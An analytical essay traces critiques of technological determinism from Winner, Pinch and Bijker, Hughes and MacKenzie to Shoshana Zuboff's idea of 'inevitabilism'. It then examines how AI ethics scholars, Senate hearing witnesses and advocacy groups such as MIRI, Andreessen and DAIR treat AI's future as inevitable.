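# Zuboff's "inevitabilism" and the critique of technological determinism, applied to AI

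## Technological determinism and its critics before AI

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society in ways society cannot refuse, or both. Most of its critics work in the history and philosophy of technology or in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make, use and govern science and technology. They developed their case largely between the 1970s and the 1990s, through studies of bicycles, farm machines and power grids. In 2019 the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff drew on this work, especially that of the political theorist Langdon Winner, when she gave the name "inevitabilism" to the ideology that presents a particular technological future as certain and beyond human choice. Scholars of AI ethics now use the same arguments against claims that AI's path is fixed.

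The debate over technological determinism involves three questions: whether people will develop a technology at all, what form they will give it, and how it will affect society. Someone can think the answer to one is certain in advance and the answers to the other two are open. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

### Two claims under one name

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980, reprinted 1986), Winner uses "naive determinism" for the view that technology develops solely through an internal dynamic and then, with nothing else intervening, moulds society to fit its patterns. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman separate these two claims in their *Introductory essay* (1999) to a collection on the social shaping of technology. They treat the first as a theory of technology and the second as a theory of society, and they judge them differently.

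MacKenzie and Wajcman think the theory of society, that technical change causes social change, is partly true. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could strike hard without falling off, which made mounted shock combat possible. That kind of fighting was expensive, and White argued that Frankish society reorganised itself around an elite of landed warriors to pay for it. But the stirrup had no such effect in England before the Norman Conquest. Among the Franks, the change also depended on other conditions. Trade had declined until land was the only reliable wealth, and rulers could seize land to give to knights. The example therefore supports only a "soft" determinism, in which technology is one cause among several. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the theory of technology, the idea that technical change arrives from outside society.

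The opposite combination is coherent as well. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its components exist: given the boat and the steam engine, the steamboat must follow. A person could accept that and still hold that a society may leave the steamboat tied to the dock. Winner has a case of roughly this kind in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, the basic elements of a railway. The engine remained a toy, and the cart's only use was to wheel gods onto the stage in plays. (Ogburn himself went the other way. His "cultural lag" thesis had institutions trailing behind technology by some years, so he comes close to holding both claims.)

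Ogburn and Thomas's best evidence was that several people often invent the same thing independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman also object that these "same" inventions, on closer inspection, tend to differ in ways that matter. If so, the evidence bears on whether an invention of a general kind will appear, and much less on the form it will take.

MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that it matters which claim a person holds, because the theory of technology encourages passivity. People who believe that technology just changes will ask how to adapt to it and stop asking how to shape it. This passivity is worse because the theory of society is partly true, and the technology they have stopped trying to shape does affect how they live.

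### Winner on drift and sleepwalking

*Autonomous Technology* is an odder book than a plain attack on determinism. Winner writes that determinism in its strongest sense depends on two hypotheses about society: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. He accepts the usual objections that nobody can isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets and politics and prove it primary, and that technologies are themselves shaped by the societies that build them.

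Winner also criticizes those who make this methodological point and conclude that society is free to choose. He thinks they have made the interesting question taboo. Railways, electrification and mass communications did shape modern life, and few of the people living with them remember being consulted. Winner retains a modest position from Karl Marx, in which each generation inherits technology it never chose. That technology shapes what people need, so the need to get about becomes a need for cars and airlines. Most change consists of small adaptations that no one experiences as a decision about society.

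His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland, after snowmobiles reached them in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first one for fishing trips. The herders adopted it because it let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation. They then stopped the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the reindeer went wild. Herds shrank, possibly because stampedes strained pregnant females. Buying and running the machines took cash, and many families sold their stock and left herding. A highly egalitarian society now had winners, losers and, for the first time, unemployed people. The Skolts had deliberately chosen the snowmobile but none of these consequences, and Pelto concluded that neither "techno-economic determinism" nor "cultural causation" explained what had happened.

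Winner calls this pattern "technological drift", meaning change that accumulates through unanticipated consequences without anyone having chosen the result. He draws on the economist Robert Heilbroner, whose *Do Machines Make History?* treated determinism as the problem of a particular epoch, one in which the forces of technical change have been released but few means of guiding them have been developed. Drift poses a problem for the standard American model of democracy, which assumes that people notice their interests, organise and fight for them. When the effects of a technology are unforeseen and quick, the groups that would have opposed it form after the damage and can only ask for compensation.

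Winner attributes only part of this to complexity. He points out that anyone could have foreseen cities getting louder and limited the noise before it harmed people's health. Unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. He thinks modern societies are partly aware of this. They expect new technology to do more than its makers planned, count on the pleasant surprises, and put up with the unpleasant ones in the name of progress. He calls this willing acceptance "voluntary determinism".

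Winner treats the pressure created by a technology's operating requirements separately from drift. Whoever wants the technology must supply what it needs to operate. Cars, for example, need factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Winner calls this the technological imperative. It is ordinary reasoning about means and ends, extended to what the means themselves require, and he insists there is nothing occult in it.

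In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner shifted the emphasis to "technological somnambulism". People "willingly sleepwalk", a phrase quoted in boundary 2 online's review of the book, while technology rearranges the world around them. According to *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of teaching notes on the chapter, he prefers this term to determinism because determinism claims too much and overlooks genuine choices that come up along the way. The notes also trace the sleepwalking to two beliefs, that new technology is the only reliable source of improvement and that tools are neutral, good or bad only in their use. Unlike the metaphor of drift, which puts nobody at fault, sleepwalking implies that people can wake up.

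### The tomato harvester and two kinds of choice

By 1980 Winner was also criticizing a common reply to determinism. Many social scientists had adopted the maxim that technology itself does not matter, only the social or economic system around it. He calls this the social determination of technology and considers it a needed corrective, but one that misleads when taken literally. If the interests behind a machine explain everything about it, sociologists have no reason to study the machine itself and can go back to studying interest groups as before.

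He uses the mechanical tomato harvester to argue that the analysis should include the machine itself. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s. In one pass, it cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Hand crews had to go through the field three or four times. Breeders produced hardier, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the handling. The machine cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand.

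The tomato harvester cost more than $50,000, which only a large grower could justify. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while tomato production rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university answered that accepting the charge would rule out all research with any practical use.

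Winner cites William Friedland and Amy Barton, two students of the controversy, who say the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. He attributes the concentration to agricultural research at public universities, which had favoured large agribusiness for decades before the machine was designed. Different research priorities might have produced a different machine, which counts against the idea that technology follows an internal logic. But the machine was not incidental either, because its size and price contributed greatly to the concentration.

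Winner uses cases like this to distinguish two kinds of choice. The first is whether to develop and adopt a technology at all, as in disputes over dams, nuclear reactors and supersonic aircraft. The second is how to design and arrange it once people have decided to adopt it. When engineers added electronic sorters to the harvester, they changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California farming, though no one had reconsidered whether to have a harvester. The historian David Noble found the same with automated machine tools, where two systems with similar components gave managers and workers different amounts of control over the shop floor.

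Winner argues that a society has the most choice when it first introduces a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". One of his examples suggests that he overstates this. He notes that disabled Americans in the 1970s forced the redesign of buses, buildings and pavements that had shut them out, so a society can recover some flexibility later, at some expense.

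He also makes a stronger claim, that some technologies allow little flexibility at any stage. The atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command under any government. He extended the argument to plutonium fuel, which he expected to bring surveillance and background checks as uranium ran short. MacKenzie and Wajcman, writing in 1999, observed that uranium had not run short and that the modest recycling of spent fuel had not reduced anyone's civil liberties. They still thought the general form of the argument deserved attention. It does, but his failed prediction is a reason to doubt that anyone, including critics of technology, can predict a society's future from its machines.

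The essay's most famous example is its least secure. Winner reports, from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, that Moses had some two hundred bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the claim about Moses's intention rested on two interviews, at least one of them almost half a century after the event. American parkways barred buses and trucks anyway, and people without cars could reach the beaches by other roads or by rail. But Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella later compared twenty bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. Campanella also holds, according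 to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, that the design copied earlier parkways in Westchester County and that the ban on buses had nothing to do with race. The measurements therefore lend some support to the story about motive, but because buses were banned anyway, the height of the bridges made little difference. The harvester is a better example because its effects can be seen in counts of farms and jobs, and the argument doesn't depend on a theory of anyone's character.

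### The bicycle and its critics

*The social construction of facts and artefacts*, by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), starts from the origins of technologies, whereas Winner started from their consequences. Pinch and Bijker borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs must be explained by the same kinds of cause, so a belief's truth cannot explain why people accept it. Applied to machines, the rule forbids saying that a design won because it was the best. The resulting approach, the social construction of technology, explains a technology's final form by the groups that competed to define it.

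Pinch and Bijker used the bicycle as their case. A researcher begins by finding the "relevant social groups", whose members share a meaning for the object. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists. The same quality that daring young men enjoyed in the high front wheel made it a hazard to other riders, so in a sense they were looking at different machines. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. It ends in "closure", when no relevant group still sees a problem and designers stop redesigning. Sometimes it is enough to declare the problem solved, for instance in an advertisement for improved safety.

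The air tyre reached closure less directly. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the case, John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. But they cared about speed, and the tyre turned out to be fast. It succeeded by solving a problem Dunlop had not set out to solve, and after 1898 riders took it and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

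This is good evidence that the bicycle did not reach its modern form along a single path set by the technology itself. It is weaker evidence that society decides everything, because the racers decided that speed was what mattered, but their decision did not make the tyre fast.

Winner attacked the constructivist approach in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that its practitioners explained how technologies arise but showed almost no interest in how those technologies then affect people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to those who never got a say. Pinch and Bijker, for their part, had called the literature on the philosophy of technology "rather disappointing". Pinch, Mark Elam and Steve Woolgar joined the argument that followed Winner's article. Woolgar had already made the constructivist case against Winner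 in 1991, arguing that Winner treats the effects of a technology as settled fact, when sociologists should also study rival accounts of those effects.

The Moses bridges partly support Woolgar, since their effects were contestable. But Joerges contested them with evidence about bus regulations and railway lines, and he faults Woolgar and his followers for losing sight of the world outside the texts. The bicycle study can be partly defended against the charge that it excludes groups, because it lists people who hated bicycles as well as people who bought them. Its method identifies groups by what they say about an object, though, and farm workers who lose their jobs after engineers have settled a design may have said nothing while it could still be changed. Winner had described this problem of latecomers in 1977, and it is hard to see how a study that ends at closure could address it.

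Some writers sympathetic to the approach tried to correct its weaknesses. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* extended Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle and criticised them for separating a technology's development from its wider social context and for saying too little about who their social groups were. The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, started from Winner's critique but still urged philosophers to read the constructivists' case studies.

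### Momentum and expectation

The historian Thomas Hughes thought technological determinists and social constructivists were both partly right. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he studied electricity supply as a system that included banks and factories as well as generators. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that a system's course depends on both social pulls and constraints and what the technical material makes possible. As the system grows, it acquires "technological momentum", which is inertia from sunk capital, trained staff and organisations whose survival depends on the system. *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of a collection on determinism, places the idea midway between determinism and social constructivism.

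Momentum is more than a compromise because it accounts for a system's age. Society largely shapes a young system, but the system does more of the shaping as it matures. The constructivists' account of the bicycle and the determinists' account of the power grid can therefore both be fair, since they describe different stages. Momentum also doesn't make a system's course inevitable. In an interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes cites the small-town councils of Victorian England that held up electrification for years, and concludes that technology is quite tamable. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Momentum*, likewise denies that technology is fate, while granting that great forces steer it and that some of them come from technology itself. These accounts don't establish how much momentum a given system has, which is usually what people are arguing about.

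MacKenzie gave people's expectations a larger causal role than Hughes did. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), he disputed the idea, popular among economists, that technologies follow "natural trajectories". Part of his answer is that technologies "may be best because they have triumphed, rather than triumphing because they are best". He explains this through returns to adoption. The more people use a technology, the more experience and research money it attracts, and the better it gets, while its rivals stagnate. An early lead, whatever its cause, can therefore grow into real superiority.

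Expectations work in a similar loop. If inventors, investors and customers believe a technology has a future, they put effort and money into it, and the results confirm the belief. MacKenzie's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a leading microchip doubles at a steady rate, originally every year. He argued that the law, which the industry treated almost as a fact of nature, had become a self-fulfilling prediction because firms planned their research and investment around the expected doubling and so produced it. He did not think this made the trend unreal or fraudulent. Money also depends on shared expectations, since people accept it because they expect others to.

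The argument had little evidence behind it. MacKenzie himself complained, in a passage that Mollick (2006) quotes in a history of Moore's law, that scarcely any published research had examined what produced the pattern. The doubling period had also lengthened to eighteen months by the time MacKenzie and Wajcman described it, so belief had not kept the trend to its original schedule. MacKenzie allowed for this, noting that many confident forecasts fail when they run into the "obduracy of both the physical and the social world". Expectations can keep money and engineers committed to a physically possible technology and away from its alternatives, but they cannot overcome physical limits.

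## Zuboff's account of inevitabilism

Shoshana Zuboff, now professor emerita at Harvard Business School, began studying computers in the workplace in the late 1970s. In her first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she argued that companies could use information technology to strip workers of autonomy or to give them knowledge that managers had kept to themselves. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a mostly hostile essay on her career, Morozov (2019) stresses that she meant this as a real choice. As late as 2009 she was praising Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), where she introduced the word "inevitabilism", is about a choice she thinks went wrong.

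Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean an economic order that takes data on human experience and sells predictions of behaviour. She traces it to Google in 2001. Until then, the company had used some of its records of people's searches to improve the search engine and treated the rest as waste. After the dot-com crash, with investors pressing for revenue, it began using the records to predict which advertisements a person was likely to click. Zuboff calls the data beyond what a service needs "behavioural surplus". Advertisers buy the predictions made from users' data. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. In her account, competition then drove companies to collect more data, to extend collection to cars, homes and bodies, and finally to steer behaviour, because the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it.

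### The argument of chapter 7

Zuboff's discussion of inevitabilism starts from "ubiquitous computing", which means putting networked sensors and computers into nearly everything. Joseph Paradiso, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that its arrival would be "a revolutionary phase shift" like the arrival of the web. Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen, both then at Google, opened *The New Digital Age* (2013) by forecasting that everyone on Earth would soon be connected, and cited Moore's law in support. When critics objected, they replied in the paperback edition that many of the changes they described were inevitable: "They're coming." Zuboff thinks such talk is common enough in Silicon Valley to count as an ideology, and one that its believers rarely examine.

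Her main objection is that this certainty leaves little room for politics. Paradiso imagined information streaming directly into people's eyes and ears. To protect privacy, he suggested that the law might give people control of data generated near them, so that they could encrypt or withhold it. Zuboff replies that this leaves each person to defend themselves against a system that surrounds them. She adds that nobody has asked whether people want to live inside that system, or who has the authority to decide.

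She then compares the forecasters with Karl Marx. The historians Frank and Fritzie Manuel had argued that utopian writers before the late eighteenth century put the perfect society on a remote island, while modern ones put it in the future and claimed that history was heading there. Zuboff counts Marxism among these modern utopias and quotes the *Communist Manifesto*, in which the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat are "equally inevitable". The comparison works well as a warning against confident prophecy, but it fits badly with her next claim, that every doctrine of inevitability attacks people's capacity to act. Generations of Marxists organised parties and strikes in the belief that history was on their side. Believing that a future is certain may lead people who dread it to give up, but it may also make those who want it work harder.

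In the next part of the chapter, "Men Made It", Zuboff argues that powerful people have long blamed technology for their own decisions. She writes that the criminal justice system, not the ankle bracelet, monitors a prisoner. Her main example comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which agents of a bank evict farming families in Oklahoma. The agents explain that every man in the bank hates what it does, but the bank is a monster: "Men made it, but they can't control it." Zuboff answers that men and women made surveillance capitalism and can control it, but "merely choose not to do so".

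Zuboff's conclusion holds up better for governments than for any single executive, whose competitors may take whatever business he gives up. Similarly, if one of Steinbeck's agents had refused to evict anybody, the bank would have sent another. Legislatures had more power, and in 1933 Minnesota and other states passed laws to delay foreclosures, although these protected owners with mortgages and Steinbeck's families were tenants. So the agents were roughly right that they couldn't stop the evictions themselves, but wrong that people couldn't control the bank.

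Zuboff relies on Winner to explain the public's part. She quotes his remark that people accepted technological disruption as inevitable because nobody asked about other possibilities, and she adopts his idea of drift. Winner wrote that people later look back with curiosity on what they have done to themselves, and Zuboff adds remorse. But Winner describes effects that no one planned, such as those of the snowmobile on the Skolt Sámi, while Zuboff describes many executives who knew what they were building and hid it. Winner helps explain why the public went along, but he gives her no evidence that anyone was using talk of inevitability as a cover. She turns to people inside the industry for that evidence.

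### Fifty-two interviews

Between 2012 and 2015 Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists and specialists in the internet of things from 19 companies, mainly in Silicon Valley. They had a combined 586 years of experience. She asked all of them why so many people say that ubiquitous computing is inevitable. By her account, nearly every one saw this rhetoric as a "Trojan horse" for economic imperatives, and all of them regretted how little critical discussion it received.

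A marketing director whose firm sold software for linking smart devices told Zuboff that most consumers felt no need for them, but that Silicon Valley had decided this must be the next big thing "so that firms here can grow". This is good testimony because the director made a living from selling the idea.

The design is weak, though. Zuboff asked why people make the claim, and a cynical explanation is a natural answer. An interviewee who thought the claim was simply true would have had to volunteer that view. She does not report how she found the 52, how many others declined, what they knew about her views, or how she analysed the answers. She writes "nearly every" without saying how many dissented. "Trojan horse" is also a phrase she uses elsewhere in her own voice, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the answers and how much from her summary. She might have learned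 more by asking what share of household goods would be online in ten years, and what could prevent it.

Zuboff quotes three of the answers at length, and two of the three speakers call the outcome inevitable themselves. One, a systems architect, compares connecting the world's objects to reaching the Pacific: "It's manifest destiny." (This concedes more than the architect may have meant to. The United States reached the Pacific by purchase, treaty and war, and "manifest destiny" was a slogan for people who wanted it to.)

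The other is a senior engineer who describes machine learning as a hammer, cheap sensors as a vast pile of nails, and the unconnected world as an unbroken stretch of board. The engineer argues that every nail makes money, so you keep hammering "unless somebody makes you stop", and that the internet of everything is inevitable because nobody is there to stop you. This is a conditional forecast of what companies will do when something is profitable and no one forbids it. A regulator with enough power would remove the condition. Heilbroner had tied determinism to periods with few means of guiding technical change, and the engineer is describing such a period while living in it. The engineer could agree with everything Zuboff writes about motives and still be right about the outcome if no regulator intervened.

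### Evidence beyond motive

A speaker's interest in a claim does not make the claim false. In 2010, solar panel makers stood to gain from forecasting that panels would get cheaper, and panels did get cheaper. Even if all 52 interviewees were right about why companies talk of inevitability, ubiquitous computing might have been coming anyway.

Zuboff's best evidence against inevitabilism is the history of Google's search records. The company first used them to improve search and then, with much the same technology, to sell advertising, so the technology did not determine how they were used. She makes a similar point about Schmidt's response in 2009 to a question about Google's practice of keeping search histories indefinitely. He said that search engines do retain such information for some time. Since engineers can build a search engine that deletes its records, Schmidt was describing a company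 policy as if it were a property of the technology.

Zuboff's argument is convincing about the form a technology takes, but less so about whether anyone could have prevented the advertising model. Although she shows that people chose surveillance capitalism, a different choice by Google may not have changed much. Investors wanted revenue, advertisers were willing to pay, and Facebook soon developed the model further, so another company might well have found the same business.

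She also has evidence that the public did not ask for it. In a 2009 survey, between 73 and 86 per cent of Americans rejected targeted advertising once they learned how companies gathered the data. In a 2015 survey, 91 per cent of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair trade for collecting personal information without their knowledge. People kept using the services, and Zuboff's explanation is that they depended on them for work, school and friends. She may be right, but we can't tell from the surveys whether people stayed because they were dependent or because they didn't mind the data collection very much.

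One of Zuboff's own examples, however, suggests that people can sometimes predict quite well what engineers will be able to build. Shortly before she introduces inevitabilism, she recalls that in 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn described computers that would track every vehicle and listen in on conversations, which he called "a twenty-first century nightmare". Zuboff wants to know how the nightmare became ordinary. But the ability to build a technology doesn't determine how it is used. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had remarked that it was now easier for a lender just to have a monitoring system stop a car from starting and signal where to collect it. A legislature could forbid that use without forbidding the sensor. Zuboff accepts that a world full of connected sensors is imaginable without surveillance capitalism. Her argument therefore challenges the assumption that sensors must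 serve surveillance capitalism, but does little to dispute the forecast that they will be everywhere.

### Laws of motion

Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalism has its own "laws of motion" and that companies obey an "extraction imperative" and a "prediction imperative", which is awkward language for an opponent of inevitability. DiBella (2019), who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, observes that Zuboff opposes determinism yet lets descriptions of ideology direct her theory of history. DiBella also notes that Zuboff distances herself from Marxism because she considers it economically determinist, which makes the inconsistency sharper. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, finds a grand historical plot in her earlier work with James Maxmin too. In that work, individuals become ever more autonomous, and their desires always exist before an entrepreneur such as Josiah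 Wedgwood or Henry Ford releases them.

Morozov comes closest to accusing her of economic determinism. He quotes her remark that asking Google to protect privacy is like "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck", concludes that her imperatives are almost evolutionary, and adds that no policy has ever shortened a giraffe's neck. According to a detailed Spanish summary of his essay by cristobalrn (2021), *Capitalism’s new clothes*, he also finds a circular argument in the book: companies practise surveillance capitalism because its imperatives require it, and the evidence for the imperatives is that companies practise it. Morozov thinks the ordinary pursuit of long-term profit explains more. Amazon uses data from its Kindle reader both to recommend books and to advertise, so it fits neither of Zuboff's two types, companies that improve their service and companies that modify behaviour. Uber lost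 billions of dollars a year trying to beat its competitors, and Morozov doubts that its investors were paying for data.

In an article published the same year as the book, Zuboff answers the problem raised by the giraffe comparison by describing surveillance capitalism as an economic creation, which democracies can therefore contest, constrain or even outlaw. On this reading, the imperatives apply only to companies that stay in the business, much as Winner's technological imperative applies only to people who want the technology. Ford could not have made each Model T by hand without raising its prices, but a government could still limit the hours its workers spent on the line. Zuboff was arguing against the hope that Google would reform itself, and the imperatives are a reason to legislate instead.

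That resolves the contradiction but not the circularity. Morozov's own theory is no less economic than Zuboff's, but it leaves more outcomes open because a company that wants profit can change its business model. Zuboff also goes too far in the same article when she calls the economic orientation the puppet master and technology the puppet. Winner's tomato harvester is a counterexample to that claim.

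Her reply also has a practical difficulty. She argues that Americans tamed industrial capitalism by using their leverage as workers and customers, and that surveillance capitalists need ordinary people much less. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked at about $225 billion. Google reached $532 billion by the end of 2016 without ever employing more than 75,000. If that leverage has gone, a ban is possible in principle, but it is unclear who would secure it. DiBella finds no convincing account of collective action in the book, and mentions a San Francisco ordinance against facial recognition software and employees whose walkouts ended a Google collaboration with the US military. DiBella fears that the book will leave many readers paralysed, which is the effect Zuboff attributes to inevitabilism.

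### The "Google city" in Toronto

Zuboff moves from inevitabilism to cities, where she expects the surveillance capitalists' ambitions to come together. Her main example is Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It had installed several hundred free internet kiosks in New York, and its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, spoke of a "Google city". She leaves open whether the idea will succeed.

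Inevitabilism was tested in Toronto, where in October 2017 a public development agency, Waterfront Toronto, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a neighbourhood with sensors throughout. The site, Quayside, covered about 12 acres by the lake, but the plan that the company published in June 2019 covered about 190. By then residents were campaigning against the project and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had gone to court. In October 2019 the agency held the company to the original 12 acres, and Sidewalk Labs gave up its proposal for a new trust to govern the data. The company abandoned the project on 7 May 2020. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" in the first months of the pandemic.

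Sidewalk Labs, a rich company with strong political backing, announced what one part of Toronto would become, and it did not happen. The concessions of October 2019 are better evidence for Zuboff than the cancellation, because a public body extracted them before the pandemic. Doctoroff's explanation spared the company from admitting defeat, but it could still be true. Opposition may also have contributed indirectly, by delaying the project and shrinking it to a size that was harder to make profitable, though nobody can say how much. The cancellation did little to slow ubiquitous sensing, which kept spreading through phones, doorbells and cars. Toronto therefore counts more against the prediction that cities would have to accept sensors on a company's terms than against the prediction that sensors would be everywhere.

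### Zuboff on AI

Zuboff has since extended her theory to AI. In an El País interview by Nagovitch (2025), *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, she described AI as "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand". She applauded the European Union's attempts to curb large technology companies, urged it not to give in to pressure from Donald Trump, and called for going beyond regulation to abolition. Zuboff (2022) had already argued in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* that a society could not have both, that regulation alone would not be enough, and that democracies keep the authority to abolish the operations on which surveillance capitalism rests.

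She did not use the word "inevitabilism" in the interview, and it is mostly other writers who have applied that part of her work to AI. Profile Books lists her next book, still untitled, for 18 March 2027. The publisher describes it as a call for new institutions, rights and laws against surveillance capitalism, and does not mention AI.

Her view of AI is partly persuasive, since developers have trained their models on enormous amounts of material that people produced for other purposes, usually without asking them. But by her own definition, surveillance capitalists sell predictions of people's behaviour to someone else, while a company that charges for the use of a model sells a service to its user. Morozov's theory fits this case better. In cristobalrn's summary, he points out that if companies seek profit rather than behavioural surplus, the main digital business could shift from personalised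 advertising to cloud computing or AI. An AI company funded by subscriptions might still collect far too much data, but a ban on selling behavioural predictions would leave most of its business intact.

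## How scholars of AI ethics use the argument

Few of the scholars who now criticise talk of AI's inevitability cite Zuboff for the idea. Some draw on Winner, others on later work in STS, and the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz starts from the philosophy of language. They variously use the argument to explain why lawmakers pass over certain policies, to show that people who disagree about almost everything else share an assumption, and, in Véliz's case, to explain how a forecast can bring about the future it describes.

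### What the senators heard

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped the witnesses by the interests they represented and looked for recurring ideas in about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often voiced and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that the American companies building it serve American values.

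William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, made the claim about development most plainly. He told the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button. This is a good argument about published algorithms but a weaker one about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training those models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which NVIDIA sells and which can't be sent electronically like software. Leach makes the related point that the largest models depend on infrastructure a few companies control.

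Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, applied similar reasoning to the pause in AI development that some experts had called for. He told the second hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush, with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach interprets this as a legislator following the logic of inevitability and concluding that Congress will not slow or meaningfully shape AI. But the reason Blumenthal gave was a lack of rules, and Congress makes rules. He was much like Zuboff's engineer, who expected the hammering to go on until somebody stopped it, except that Blumenthal belonged to a body that could stop it.

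He had also heard from two signatories of the best-known letter calling for a pause, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified at that same hearing. Despite his doubts about a pause, he still supported fairly demanding regulation. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build the most capable models.

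Leach shows that witnesses and senators said similar things, but not that the senators learned them from the witnesses. The genie metaphor fits this explanation poorly, because Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally used it. Leach has better evidence on benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that his company's tools might one day help cure cancer but that its current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. He may have taken this from Altman or from the press, where the claim was common. To establish influence, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed beforehand, or find comparable senators who had heard different witnesses.

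It is also hard to tell how common each idea was, because Leach gives representative quotations but no counts. The number of industry witnesses is uncertain too. In the text, Leach counts ten among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes eight of them simply as "tech industry".

Leach also notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and warned in the same hearings that heavy regulation would stall it. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that AI will arrive whatever Congress does, and that Congress can affect only which country leads. In that case, "inevitable" describes AI in general, and the witnesses were lobbying over who builds it and under what rules.

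Leach chose early hearings because of Winner's claim that a society has the most choice when it first introduces a technology. Leach also borrows Winner's observation that people dismissed opponents of the tomato harvester as "antitechnology". The paper cites Zuboff only for surveillance capitalism.

### One assumption in three camps

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare groups that mostly see one another as opponents. They draw on the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who uses "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the visions of a desirable future that a society shares and builds into its institutions. They cite neither Zuboff nor Winner.

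They distinguished three groups by what each considers the main risk, and picked one manifesto-style text by a prominent author or organisation in each. *The Problem* (2025) represents warnings of extinction and is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation in that field. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholarship on present harms. They then compared the future each author hopes for or fears, the social order and values behind it, the role each gives to science and technology, and how much each thinks people can do to change AI's course.

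Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR's researchers, unexpectedly, all treat the future as predetermined unless their own remedy is adopted. MIRI expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments build a global "off switch". Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance as long as regulators keep out of the way. DAIR's researchers expect AI to entrench existing inequalities unless the people it harms organise against it.

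That condition weakens the finding considerably. Predicting what will happen unless people act is not determinism. MIRI's off switch would be pointless if nothing could halt development, and Andreessen would have no reason to attack regulators he thought powerless. DAIR's researchers say that declining to build a system can be the right decision. So none of the three holds what MacKenzie and Wajcman call the theory of technology, in which technical change arrives from outside society. They are closer to the theory of society, because each is confident about what AI will do to people under present arrangements and leaves little room for moderate rules to change the result.

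The sample is also very small, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge by calling it a snapshot. Their account of critical scholarship is inconsistent. They write that such scholarship suggests governance is futile, then in the next sentence that it favours regulation and has informed the European Union's AI Act.

They cite stronger evidence from an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their plans for it differed. In this case the shared belief is about AI's development, and governments with very different political systems hold it.

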